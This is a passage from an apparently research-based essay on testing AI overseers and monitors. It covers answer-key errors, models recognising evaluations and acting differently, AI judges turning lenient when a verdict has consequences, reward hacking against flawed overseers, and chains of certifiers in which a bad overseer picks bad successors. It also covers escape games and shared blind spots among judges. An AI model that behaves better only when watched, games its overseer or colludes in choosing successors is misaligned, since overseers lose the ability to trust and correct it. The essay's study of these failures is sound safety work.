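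The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose 5% of the key's answers are wrong and a 95% accurate overseer makes exactly the same mistakes. It would score 100%, while a 99% accurate overseer with independent errors would score 94.1%. A company that picked the higher scorer would get the worse overseer. The overseer and the key could easily share mistakes if the same AI model, or a closely related one, wrote the key.

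Having seen the key can have a similar effect. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter that the problem description did not explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A high score on items with faulty keys can therefore indicate that the model has seen the answers.

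### Grading a critique

Even with a perfect key, somebody has to compare it with what the overseer wrote. Suppose the key lists a loop at line 212 that runs one step too far, and the overseer writes, "This function may fail on some inputs, probably because of how it handles the end of the list." The overseer may have spotted the flaw, or it may have made a vague remark that would fit many functions.

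In the 2022 critiques study, the people who wrote the flawed summaries made these decisions. AuditBench used an AI model instead, which is cheaper but adds an AI overseer whose reliability someone has to establish.

Let *d* be the finder's true detection rate. Let *g* be the share of successful critiques that the grader accepts, and *h* the share of unsuccessful ones that it wrongly accepts. The measured detection rate is

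*dg* + (1 − *d*)*h*.

With *g* = 95% and *h* = 10%, a finder that detects 20% of flaws appears to detect 27%, and one that detects 95% appears to detect about 91%. When the true detection rate is near 67%, the two kinds of grading error cancel out and the score is accurate.

Letting the overseer make several guesses, as AuditBench did, makes a lenient grader more costly. If a grader wrongly accepted just 2% of bad guesses, independently of each other, an auditor that knew nothing but had ten guesses would still succeed 18% of the time. (The 2% is an illustration, not AuditBench's measured rate.)

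The engineer can test the grader with known-answer items too. She can take the finder's critique of one module and pair it with the key entry for another. The correct verdict is almost always "no match", and a grader that accepts many of these pairs is too lenient. But these are easy cases. To test the grader on a vague critique of the right module, she needs people to decide whether the critique counts as a match, and they may disagree.

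Grading programs can also be wrong. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) compared the tests that a coding model wrote for its own programs with tests by a separate AI verifier that had not seen the coding model's conversation or tests. The researchers planted 46 faults in three small services and counted how many each set of tests caught. They excluded any test that failed on a reference program they took to be correct, since such a test presumably required the wrong behaviour.

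The researchers excluded 323 of the verifiers' tests for seeming to require the wrong behaviour, but 282 of these had failed because of a bug in the researchers' own program. It ran every test without supplying inputs, so tests that needed inputs crashed whatever they were testing. The tests that really required the wrong behaviour were only 0.7% to 2.3% of the total, depending on the type of verifier.

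The two-stage verifier caught 95% of the planted faults, compared with 85% for the coding model's own tests, and the main conclusion was the same after the researchers repaired the scoring. But when they used the verifier's tests to decide whether a program was ready for release, the tests blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. That number fell to 8 when they fixed the bug and to 2 when they removed all invalid tests.

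The coding model exposed the bug by rejecting the verifier's complaints and explaining that the tests had run without their inputs. Sion and April conclude that the software that runs the tests also needs checking. A program that runs hundreds of tests by different authors is harder to check than a script that compares two line numbers.

### Where checking could stop

Two preprints from 2026 give different accounts of where a chain of checks can end. Yin classifies methods of verification by the source of the standard they apply and by what a pass guarantees:

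| Level | Source of the standard | What a pass guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI model itself | Nothing | The model says it checked its work |
| 1 | A rule taken from the problem's text | The answer fits the rule | A format check |
| 2 | An independent record or measurement | The proposed answer is correct | Comparing a result with a known answer |
| 3 | A property that a program can fully decide | Nothing with that property is missing | Solving an equation and comparing all the roots |
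| 4 | A proof system for a whole field | The same, throughout that field | A proof checker |
| 5 | Any property whatever | Impossible to achieve | None |

Level 3 differs from level 2 because an answer can be correct but incomplete. In one of Yin's tests, a model answered 2 to an equation whose solutions were 0 and 2. Substituting 2 into the equation showed that it worked, but only solving the equation revealed the missing 0. Yin argues that more sampling cannot turn a check by substitution into a check by solving.

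According to Yin, a chain of checks can properly stop at a proof checker, a definition or an agreed standard. Yin models the agreed standard on measurement, where laboratories calibrate their instruments against better ones until they reach a unit such as the metre, which is fixed by definition and needs no further instrument to check it.

These stopping points settle whether something meets a standard, but not whether the standard is right. A program could determine whether a repair passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but requiring a function called `get_annotation` was a mistake. Even a proof checker has this weakness, because it confirms that a proof establishes the statement someone entered, which may not be the statement they meant. Epoch AI warns of this in a benchmark of 68 mathematical conjectures, 18 of which an AI model translated into the proof checker's language.

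Yin accepts this limit and leaves the question of whether a check encodes the right property to the next level up. Yin also says that a method's level does not measure its reliability. FrontierMath would presumably be at level 2 because it uses answers recorded in advance, yet 42% of its problems had errors.

The classification also depends on judgement. AI models that independently applied a refined version of it agreed fairly well with one another (a kappa of 0.77 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Agreement between an AI model and Yin was lower, at 0.43 to 0.55. Yin has not yet tested the classification with independent human raters.

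*The Ineliminable Anchor* gives a different reason why people must keep a role. It starts from a limit on what a system's own records can show. Suppose a paper cites an article that may not exist. The citation looks the same either way, so a monitor that reads only the paper can't tell whether the article exists, and adding more monitors that read the same paper doesn't help. Somebody has to bring in outside information, in this case by searching the literature.

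That step doesn't require a person, since a program can search the literature. The argument for human involvement is about who may set the goal. If an AI system is supposed to serve people, a person or institution with the authority to do so has to decide what counts as success and when to change it. An AI system can gather evidence and give advice. The preprint concludes that this human role cannot be eliminated, even if every routine check is automatic.

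Part of this conclusion is already in the premise, because the argument covers only systems that serve human purposes and treats the goal as whatever an authorised person or institution says it is. It gives no reason to think people are good at checking. The preprint itself cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

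Authority settles some of these disputes. Most of the genuinely invalid tests in Sion and April's study demanded behaviour that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords with characters that the software could not encode. No proof or measurement can show which behaviour is right, so whoever is responsible for the service has to choose, and can then write the choice into the answer key.

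Authority can't settle a dispute about mathematics. Epoch AI can decide which problems belong in FrontierMath, but its approval can't make a wrong answer correct. The two accounts therefore apply to different questions, and Yin too leaves the standard for a person to set. Neither account helps with an error like Ballı's, where the standard was clear and an easy check was available, but nobody had done it.

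### Is checking the key easier than overseeing the work?

The new regress is arguably harmless, because each step is easier than the last. Confirming that a particular change makes a test fail is much easier than finding an unknown bug in a module, and confirming that a script compares two line numbers correctly is easier still. After a few steps, the engineer reaches something that anyone can check by looking. A sceptic could still ask why the engineer trusts her eyes, but they are a much better stopping point than the word of another AI model.

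The tester also has practical advantages over the overseer. She can check the key once, before the test and without time pressure, and use it many times. She has the original file and a record of the change, which the overseer doesn't see.

This reply works for the engineer's loop, but only if the key is easier to check than the work. With FrontierMath, confirming an answer may require a reviewer to solve much of the problem, which can take days. Experts had already vetted the problems when a May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. AI systems were thus helping to check a key that people use to test AI systems. Epoch AI planned to have people review the flagged problems thoroughly before it released corrected scores, which kept the checking from being circular. This was possible because people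 could still work through the problems themselves.

The correction raised the models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A key with many errors may therefore still be good enough for choosing between models, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a particular model is reliable enough to trust.

Reading a sample of the items takes little effort, but it mainly catches faults that affect many of them. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each source before calculating any statistics. To have a 99% chance of including at least one faulty item, the sample needs 13 items if 30% are faulty, 44 if 10% are, 90 if 5% are, and 459 if 1% are. The tester also has to recognise a faulty item when she reads it, which was easy with Ballı's two-word fragments but evidently hard with FrontierMath.

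Rechecking the items on which the key and a good overseer disagree is a more efficient way to find the key's errors. If the overseer is 95% accurate, 5% of the key is wrong and their errors are independent, they disagree on about 95 items in 1,000, and the key is wrong on half of these. Rechecking the 95 would uncover nearly all the errors in the key. If the overseer shares the key's errors, the two agree on those items, so the tester also has to recheck a random sample of the agreements. For this she needs someone who doesn't share the errors and can still tell a right answer from a wrong one.

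## Do overseers behave the same on tests and on live work?

The engineer's third premise was that the finder behaves the same way on test items as on live work. It may behave differently if it can recognise the tests, or if flaws are much rarer in live code than in the test. A score can also go out of date when the company trains a coding model against the finder's verdicts, because the finder then checks different code.

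### Recognising a test

Suppose the finder catches 60% of flaws in live work and every flaw in an item it identifies as a test. If it recognises half the test items, it scores 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80% on the test.

The engineer can't infer the live rate from the score unless she knows what share of the tests the finder recognised. A score of 95% guarantees a live rate of at least 90% if the finder recognised half the tests, but only 50% if it recognised nine in ten.

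These figures assume that the finder never mistakes live work for a test. If it does, it takes extra care over some live modules too. Let *q* be the share of test items that it takes for tests, and *p* the share of live items. Let *c* be its detection rate when it thinks it is being tested, and *u* its rate otherwise. Then

score = *qc* + (1 − *q*)*u*,

live rate = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*u*,

and the score is too high by (*q* − *p*)(*c* − *u*). If the finder in the example also takes 30% of live modules for tests, its live rate is 72%, and the score is only 8 points too high. A finder that suspects every module gets an accurate score. The error therefore depends on how well the finder tells tests from live work, and on how much its detection rate changes when it suspects a test.

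Several groups have measured how well models tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. They report the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random one from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. In the earlier study that Li and colleagues built on, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts.

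An AI overseer would probably find planted flaws harder to recognise than the evaluations in this study. Many of the evaluation transcripts contained short exam-like questions, whereas a planted flaw sits in otherwise genuine work. Li and colleagues also prompted the models to look for evaluations, so they treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, provided the models answered honestly.

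But in one of the study's experiments, every model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than transcripts written by other models. Which model wrote the transcript explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. A tester could easily leave this kind of clue by accident. If one AI model plants the engineer's flaws and a different one writes the live code, the finder might notice the difference.

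Some models mention unprompted that they may be in a test. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in one set of tests. Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. Counting remarks gives only a lower limit on how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview on this point.

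Recognising a test can also change what a model does. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were in an alignment test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, also from April 2026, reports that strengthening or suppressing the internal activity associated with this belief changed the model's behaviour on safety tests.

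### Do AI judges change their verdicts?

All of these findings concern models whose own conduct is being tested. A model that behaves better when it thinks someone is watching may not search code any harder, so the engineer can't learn much from these findings about *c* − *u* for her finder.

The closest evidence on models as overseers comes from *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), in which three open-weight models judged whether 1,520 responses were safe. Each model judged every response under four system prompts. One prompt was neutral, and each of the others added one consequence for the judged model: retraining if scores were low, permanent shutdown if scores were low, or deployment to millions of users if scores were high.

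DeepSeek-R1 changed the most in the main results. It flagged 33.1% of subtly harmful responses to the HarmBench benchmark as unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% when high scores would lead to deployment. A keyword search of its reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so reading the reasoning would not have revealed the change.

The effect was less consistent than this example suggests. On HarmBench, the judges flagged fewer responses in 30 of 36 comparisons with the neutral prompt, but on the other safety benchmark, WildGuard, in only 16 of 36. Most changes were a few percentage points. On HarmBench, the judges also flagged fewer safe responses, so they seem to have become more reluctant to flag responses in general rather than worse at telling safe ones from unsafe ones.

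Gupta and colleagues varied the stated consequences of a verdict but did not vary whether the judge thought it was in a test. Verdicts usually have consequences only on live work, though, so an overseer that becomes lenient when its verdict matters would do better on tests. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) found that judges rated an identical answer differently depending on whether they also saw what other AI agents had said, with some becoming stricter and others more lenient.

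A model that suspects a test may also stop judging the work and try to guess the answer key. OpenAI published the reasoning of a model that had to say whether an exam question about a virus was part of its developers' oversight. The model wondered at length which dataset the question came from and which reply was labeled correct, and it kept changing its mind. Live work has no answer key, so a score earned this way would not predict how well the model judges live work.

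### Gold questions

Companies that pay people online to label data have faced the same problem. They mix in gold questions, to which they already know the answers, and drop workers who get too many wrong. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) pointed out in *All That Glitters Is Gold* that a company has a limited supply of gold questions, so workers who cooperate can work out which ones they are.

In their experiment, workers who could see which questions were probably gold spent more time on them, but they didn't neglect the other questions, and the overall quality of their work rose. So a high *q* doesn't have to make the score badly wrong if workers take reasonable care over everything. But one experiment can't show that workers who are short of time, or AI overseers, would do the same.

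### Tests made from live work

The engineer can best keep the finder from recognising tests by making them out of live items. She can take a module from the finder's queue, plant a flaw in it and put it back, as long as she removes the flaw before anyone ships the code. The file names, coding style and request to the finder then match those of the surrounding modules. Only the edit itself could reveal the test, and small classifiers struggled to spot such edits in the CriticGPT study.

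Developers do something similar when they test a model's own conduct. They replay the start of a real conversation and have the model write the next reply. According to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), models then suspect an evaluation about as often as they do in ordinary use. This comparison matters because the score is accurate when *q* equals *p*. But some clues may survive. Even when Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of real conversations, the model that had written the original still affected the ratings.

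The engineer can also measure directly whether the finder recognizes tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes two methods from the UK's AI Security Institute. In one, a model sees a transcript from a test and one from real use, in random order, and must identify the test. In the other, a second model searches the first one's reasoning for remarks about being tested. If the finder can't identify the planted modules when asked, it probably doesn't recognize them unprompted.

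She could estimate *c* − *u* with a simple experiment in which she labels a random half of the planted items as tests and leaves the rest unlabelled. If the finder catches the same share of both, recognition probably matters little. If it catches many more of the labelled ones, she knows roughly how far off the score could be. Both this experiment and the direct question work best on a finder that isn't trying to deceive her, because one that was could hide the difference.

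### When flaws are rare

An overseer that never suspects a test may still behave differently on tests than on live work if it has learned how often to expect flaws. For example, the engineer might plant a flaw in half of her test modules when only one in a hundred live modules is flawed.

Psychologists have found that people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had participants search for targets in images. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half the images and 30% when they appeared in 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe similar increases across many tasks in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, and other studies have found the effect in radiologists and airport screeners.

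When targets are rare, people seem to give up the search sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report one. Wanting stronger evidence reduces false alarms as well as detections. Suppose a human reviewer catches 93% of flaws and has a false-alarm rate of 5% on a test where half the modules are flawed. If her ability stays the same on live work, where flaws are rare, but she raises her threshold until she catches only 70%, the standard model of such decisions puts her new false-alarm rate at about 0.5%. The test would then overstate both rates. The earlier calculation of how many alarms are real when flaws are rare assumed that both rates stay fixed, which may not be true of people.

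In several of the studies that Caruso and colleagues review, people became more reluctant to report rare targets only if they got feedback after each answer. Reviewers of live code rarely learn whether they were right, so the effect on them may be weaker.

It is unclear whether AI overseers show the same effect. A model that judges each module in a fresh conversation has no record of the long run of sound modules before it, so it can't become discouraged by them as a person might. But it could infer from its instructions how common flaws are, or keep a tendency from training on data where half the items were flawed. An agent that works through thousands of files in one session is exposed to the run of sound files and might adjust to it.

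*Human-Like Attention?* (2026) compared people with AI models on visual searches of varying difficulty. Models made the most errors on the searches that people found hardest, and they leaned strongly towards one answer, either "present" or "absent". This shows that models can have a biased threshold for reporting a target, but not that the threshold moves when targets become rare.

The engineer could find out by giving the finder the same planted flaws twice, once in a queue where half the modules are flawed and once in a queue where 1% are. With 300 planted flaws, the second queue needs 30,000 modules. An AI system can review that many, but people who spent 50 minutes on each, like the contractors in the CriticGPT study, would need 25,000 hours.

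### What planted targets do to the searcher

Airports already plant targets in live work. Threat image projection adds pictures of guns, bombs and other weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* lists three purposes: showing screeners threats more often, giving them feedback, and measuring their performance.

Using planted threats to keep screeners alert interferes with using them to measure performance. If planted threats make screeners more alert, the measured scores may be too high for screeners who don't regularly see planted threats. If a company tests its reviewers for a month and then stops, their performance could fall below the score it measured.

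Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, studied this with students who searched for letters. In one experiment, the targets were a T and an O, each present in a tenth of the ordinary images. The researchers mixed in extra images that always contained a target. When every extra target was a T, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, but no more of the Os. Detection of a letter improved more when the extra images showed that letter more often.

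Eye tracking showed that the students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the extra images, which may explain the result. In another experiment, extra images helped even without feedback, so the students seem to have responded mainly to how often the letter appeared.

The same may happen to people who review code. If the engineer plants only loop errors, her reviewers may get better at catching loop errors and no better at catching missing security checks. Using the planted flaws would then make them less representative of natural ones. But letters on a screen are much simpler than code, and Becker and colleagues suggest, though they have not tested it, that a varied set of planted targets might make people more alert to a whole category, such as weapons.

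Planted targets may also increase false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) had volunteers search for simulated tumours, which were present in 4% of the images. Adding extra images, which the volunteers knew about, raised the share with a target to 44%. The volunteers found more of the real targets than under a system where two people check each image, but also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that the volunteers had become better at telling targets from other images, and advised against a clinical trial.

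### Training against the overseer

Even a perfectly realistic test measures only how the finder performs on today's code. Suppose the finder catches 950 of every 1,000 flaws that a coding model produces and misses 50 of a kind it can't detect. The company then trains the coding model to avoid whatever the finder reports, which removes 90% of the flaws that the finder catches and none of the others. The same amount of code now contains 95 flaws that the finder catches and 50 that it misses.

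The code has improved a lot, but the finder's detection rate has dropped from 95% to 66%. The finder has not changed, and the coding model may not have tried to deceive it. If the engineer repeats her original test, the finder still scores 95%, because the planted flaws have the same mix as before.

Training can also make things worse by rewarding work that looks better to the overseer than it is. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes an experiment with a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A language model gives a one-word clue, and a fixed program guesses words in order of similarity to the clue until it guesses one of four bad words. The clue's true score is the number of good words, out of six, that the program guesses before the bad one.

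The overseer was another program that estimated this score, and the researchers could choose its weakness. They trained the model to get high scores from the overseer. In some runs they also rewarded the model for clues that the overseer scored too high. The table shows how often the overseer's estimate was right on new games after training.

| Overseer | Weakness | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy with the extra reward |
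|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | None | 100% | 100% |
| Lazy | Ignores two good words | 49% | 66% |
| Negligent | Ignores two bad words | 43% | 25% |
| Biased | Underrates the danger of two bad words | 41% | 22% |

With the extra reward, the negligent overseer gave clues an average score of 4.00 when the true average was 1.73. The lazy overseer tends to underestimate clues, so it became more accurate as the clues got worse and came closer to its estimates. If we looked only at its accuracy, the extra reward would seem to have helped.

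Even without the extra reward, the true score tended to level off during training while the scores given by flawed overseers kept rising. The extra reward exposes weaknesses faster, but ordinary training doesn't include it because nobody can compute the true score of live work. The lower figures therefore come from a stress test and are not a forecast of how ordinary training would go.

Some forms of help protected the overseer. In one version, the model listed the good words it was aiming for, a second model pointed out bad words the program might guess first, and the overseer only had to check these objections. The negligent overseer no longer had to look for bad words itself, and its accuracy was 91% with or without the extra reward. The biased overseer still misjudged the objections, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 65%.

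A reader of the write-up noted that the game's rules exclude convincing but wrong objections, which makes critics look more reliable than they might be elsewhere. Still, the result gives the engineer a reason to ask which weaknesses her finder has, as well as how often it errs, because two finders with the same score can perform very differently once someone trains a model against them.

### When test items become training data

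The finder can also learn from the test. If it has memorised a third of the items and would catch 60% of the flaws in the others, it scores 73%. Models do remember public material related to tests, as GPT-5.2 did with SWE-bench Verified. Training on planted flaws can improve an overseer, as it did with CriticGPT, but the engineer then needs other items to measure the improvement.

Keeping the test items and their answer key secret prevents memorisation, but the test still becomes less reliable with repeated use. Each time the company uses the score to choose between versions of the finder, it favours versions that happen to suit those items. Secrecy also makes errors in the key harder to find, because fewer people can check it.

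Replacing the test items helps with both memorisation and wear, and an AI model can plant new flaws with little effort. But 500 new loop errors differ from the old ones only in their details, so a finder trained on the old ones may do well on them and still miss other kinds of flaw. Generating new gold questions automatically also fell short in crowd work, where Checco and colleagues found that cooperating workers could still identify them.

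Once the coding model has trained against the finder, the engineer needs to plant new kinds of flaw, modelled on the mistakes the coding model makes now. She can collect some from crashes and user complaints. A second finder can supply others, as long as she never trains the coding model on its verdicts. But if both finders miss the same kinds of flaw, the coding model's remaining flaws will be concentrated among those kinds, and she won't know what to plant.

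## Does trust in one overseer carry over to the next?

So far the engineer has tested one overseer, the finder. Recursive oversight needs several overseers, each judging more capable systems than the last one did. The engineer can test them in two ways.

In a chain, a person tests only the lowest overseer against an answer key. If that overseer passes, it assesses the next one, which assesses the one after that, and so on. In direct testing, the person gives every overseer its own known-answer items and compares its verdicts with the key.

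Direct testing avoids the regress because the fifth overseer's score holds even if the fourth overseer turns out to be worthless. But the engineer needs items that are hard enough for each level. She learns little from a test on 40-line modules about an overseer that will judge systems of 2,000 files. A chain of overseers, each judging the next, needs an answer key only at the bottom, where keys are easiest to make. This makes a chain tempting wherever people rely on AI assistants this way, as in Leike's levels.

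A chain also changes the overseer's job. The engineer tested whether the finder can find bugs, but to vouch for the checker, the finder has to judge the checker's verdicts, and it could be good at one task and poor at the other. She could test the second skill by giving the finder overseers with known defects, such as models trained to ignore one kind of bug, but she would need an answer key for that test too.

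Whether trust carries over also depends on what each overseer can see. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that if each judge in a stack sees only what the previous judge passed on, later judges have no finer information than earlier ones. For example, if the finder's report leaves out line 212, a checker can't recover that line from the report alone and needs to see the code itself.

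### The share of bad overseers in a chain

Suppose 20% of the candidates at every level are bad. A good certifier rejects 90% of the bad candidates and none of the good ones, while a bad certifier passes everyone. The engineer's test against the key serves as a good certifier for the first level.

Out of 1,000 candidates, all 800 good ones pass, and so do 20 of the 200 bad ones, so 2.4% of the 820 overseers that pass are bad. These 820 certify the next level. Because the bad ones among them pass every candidate, 12.2% of bad candidates pass at this level, up from 10%, and the share of bad overseers rises to 3.0%. It reaches 3.1% at the third level and stays there at every later level.

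In general, let *b* be the share of candidates that are bad, *r* the share of bad candidates that a good certifier rejects, and *x* the share of certifiers that are bad. The share of bad overseers among those that pass is

*b*[1 − *r*(1 − *x*)] / [1 − *br*(1 − *x*)].

The result is much worse if good certifiers become less able to spot bad candidates at higher levels. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the engineer tested every level directly, with tests that weakened at the same rate.

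| Level | Bad candidates that a good certifier rejects | Bad overseers among those passed, chain | Bad overseers among those passed, direct testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 70% | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 50% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 30% | 15.5% | 14.9% |

With no tests, 20% of overseers would be bad, and by the fourth level the tests have reduced that share by only about a quarter. Nearly all of the damage comes from the weaker tests, and the length of the chain adds less than one percentage point. So direct testing helps little if its items are too easy to expose bad candidates. But the engineer can try to make those items harder, whereas in a chain she is limited to what the certifiers can notice.

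There is reason to expect certifiers to notice less at higher levels. *What Lies Beyond Perception* argues that an agent can rule out a supervisor that draws fewer distinctions than it does, but can't confirm the extra distinctions that a sharper supervisor draws. Similarly, the finder can reject a checker that overlooks bugs the finder sees, but not one that goes wrong only on bugs the finder can't see. As candidate checkers become more capable, more of the bad ones are likely to be of the second kind.

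The calculation assumes that each overseer is either good or bad, although a real one may be good at loops and bad at security. It also assumes that the share of bad candidates stays at 20%, although good overseers may be harder to build for harder work.

The most important assumption is that a bad certifier passes every candidate. Most of those candidates are good, so the chain can recover from a bad certifier. Suppose instead that each certifier appoints one successor, and a bad certifier rejects candidates until it finds a bad one, as an AI system might if it wanted a successor that shared its aims. Once the chain went bad, it would stay bad. Each level would add a 2.4% risk, so the chance that the chain had gone bad would grow with its length, reaching 22% after ten levels and about half after 28.

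### How far apart can the anchors be?

*The Ineliminable Anchor* gives a formula that fits this pessimistic case. The preprint applies it to the steps of a long task, such as the cycles in which a coding agent edits a program, tests it and tries again. Suppose each step is right with probability at least *p*, provided that all the earlier ones were right. Then *L* steps in a row are all right with probability at least *p*ᴸ. If the designer wants this to be no lower than a target *τ*, the largest number of steps between two anchors is

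*L*\* = ln *τ* / ln *p*, rounded down.

If each step is 95% reliable and the target for the whole chain is 50%, the chain can have at most 13 steps, because 0.95¹³ is 51% and 0.95¹⁴ is 49%. Raising the reliability of each step to 99% allows 68 steps. Keeping it at 95% but raising the target to 90% allows only two. The 13-step limit is an illustration, not a recommendation, since few people would accept even odds that something has gone wrong.

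In the chain where bad overseers appoint bad successors, each appointment is 97.6% reliable. For a 50% chance that every appointment is good, the formula allows 28 levels between direct tests, but for a 90% chance it allows only four. The formula applies only if *p* stays the same at every step. If the certifiers' power to reject bad candidates falls from 90% to 30%, as in the table, the chance that all four appointments are good is only 69%, compared with 91% if that power stays at 90%.

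Checks at the anchors can fail too. The preprint considers a 100-step task with checks at most 13 steps apart, each of which corrects 99% of the errors that reach it. The chance that at least one of the eight checks leaves an error uncorrected is at most 3.8%. With a single check at the end, the chance that it leaves an error is at most 1.0%. The preprint notes that these figures can't show which schedule is better, because they are upper bounds on different events. The 3.8% includes errors that a later check repairs. A check at the end also comes too late if the agent deleted a database at step 40, so the preprint recommends checks before any serious irreversible action.

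### Nested oversight in four games

The formula takes the reliability of each step as given. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate that reliability from games between language models. In each game, one model, the Guard, tries to oversee another, the Houdini, which tries to get past it.

They measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating is *E*_G and the Houdini's is *E*_H, the Guard wins with probability

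1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A Guard 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

Every model had separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini in each game. Engels and colleagues compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then to rise in a straight line with general ability, and finally to level off when more ability no longer helped. A simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. They then fitted lines to four games meant to resemble oversight:

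| Game | The Guard's task | Skill as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find the one secret Mafia member | Rises for both sides, faster for the Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Rises for the Guard, flat for the Houdini | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for hidden behaviour in a program | Rises for both sides, faster for the Houdini | 10.0% |
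| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Rises for the Guard, flat for the Houdini | 9.4% |

The last column covers nested oversight. A trusted Guard oversees a slightly stronger system, which then becomes the Guard for the next step, and so on up to the target. Engels and colleagues required every step to succeed, so they multiplied the Guard's chances of winning at each step. For each gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, they looked for the number of steps that gave the highest product.

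Suppose, for example, that each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for both sides, and that a Guard is 200 points ahead of a Houdini of equal general ability. The target is 500 points above the first Guard in general ability. In a single step, the Guard is 300 points behind at the game and wins 15% of the time. With two steps, it is 50 points behind in each, and wins each 43% of the time and both 18% of the time. With three steps, it is slightly ahead in each and wins each 55% of the time, but it wins all three only 16% of the time. Two steps are therefore best, but only slightly better than one.

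If the Guard had a 1,000-point head start and the target were 1,500 points above the Guard, a single step would succeed 5% of the time, while nine smaller steps would all succeed 93% of the time. If the Guard had no head start, splitting the gap would never help, because each added step would have at most a 50% chance of success. Small steps can extend trust to much more capable systems only if overseeing a system is much easier than evading oversight for a model of the same ability.

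The four games fell far short of that. Debate had the best figure, but a judge that picked a side at random would be right half the time. In the other games, nested oversight failed about nine times in ten, even with the best number of steps, and Engels and colleagues estimate that it would do worse against stronger systems. In Backdoor Code, where the Houdini gains more from general ability, splitting the gap in two helped only over a middle range of gaps.

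These percentages are rough. The models' general ratings ran only from 1103 to 1377, so estimates for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond the data. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, and multiplying their success rates assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the next. The models, from early 2025 or before, are long out of date. They were also told to deceive, and may have tried less hard than a system with its own reasons to do so.

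A win also means something different in each game. The first three have a sort of answer key: the researchers assigned the Mafia role, the debate questions had recorded answers, and a test input showed whether a backdoor worked. In Wargames, a Gemini model told the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, so the result depends on that model's judgement. The scoring described for Backdoor Code has no penalty for false alarms, so a Guard that flagged every program would never lose. Stronger Houdinis won more often in Backdoor Code because more of their backdoors worked, not because the backdoors were harder to spot.

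Most importantly, none of the games makes a Houdini fit to serve as a Guard. If the Guard catches the Mafia member, it has detected one deception, but the player it caught is no more trustworthy than before. The games measure how often a weaker model catches a stronger one, but each step of nested oversight also requires the stronger model to be fit to oversee the next.

### Shared blind spots

Both the certification calculation and the multiplied win rates leave out the possibility that overseers make the same mistakes. Suppose the finder and the checker each miss 10% of flaws. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of flaws get past both. If each misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that gets past both is

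*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

With a correlation of 0.56, 6% of the flaws get past both the finder and the checker. The checker then catches only about four in ten of the flaws the finder missed, although the engineer would expect nine in ten from its score.

The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses. Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors coincided 7.7 times as often as independent errors would. Models from different companies were no more independent of one another than different Gemini models were. Hossain and colleagues did not find the cause, though in their experiments with smaller models, training on preferences did not make errors more alike. They did not test bugs in code in this comparison, so the correlation there might be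 lower or higher.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had already found signs that the problem gets worse as models become more capable. They measured how much models agreed beyond what accuracy alone would produce, since two accurate models agree most of the time even if their errors are unrelated. They counted two wrong answers as agreement only if the answers were the same. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The models answered multiple-choice questions, so the trend may not hold for written reviews.

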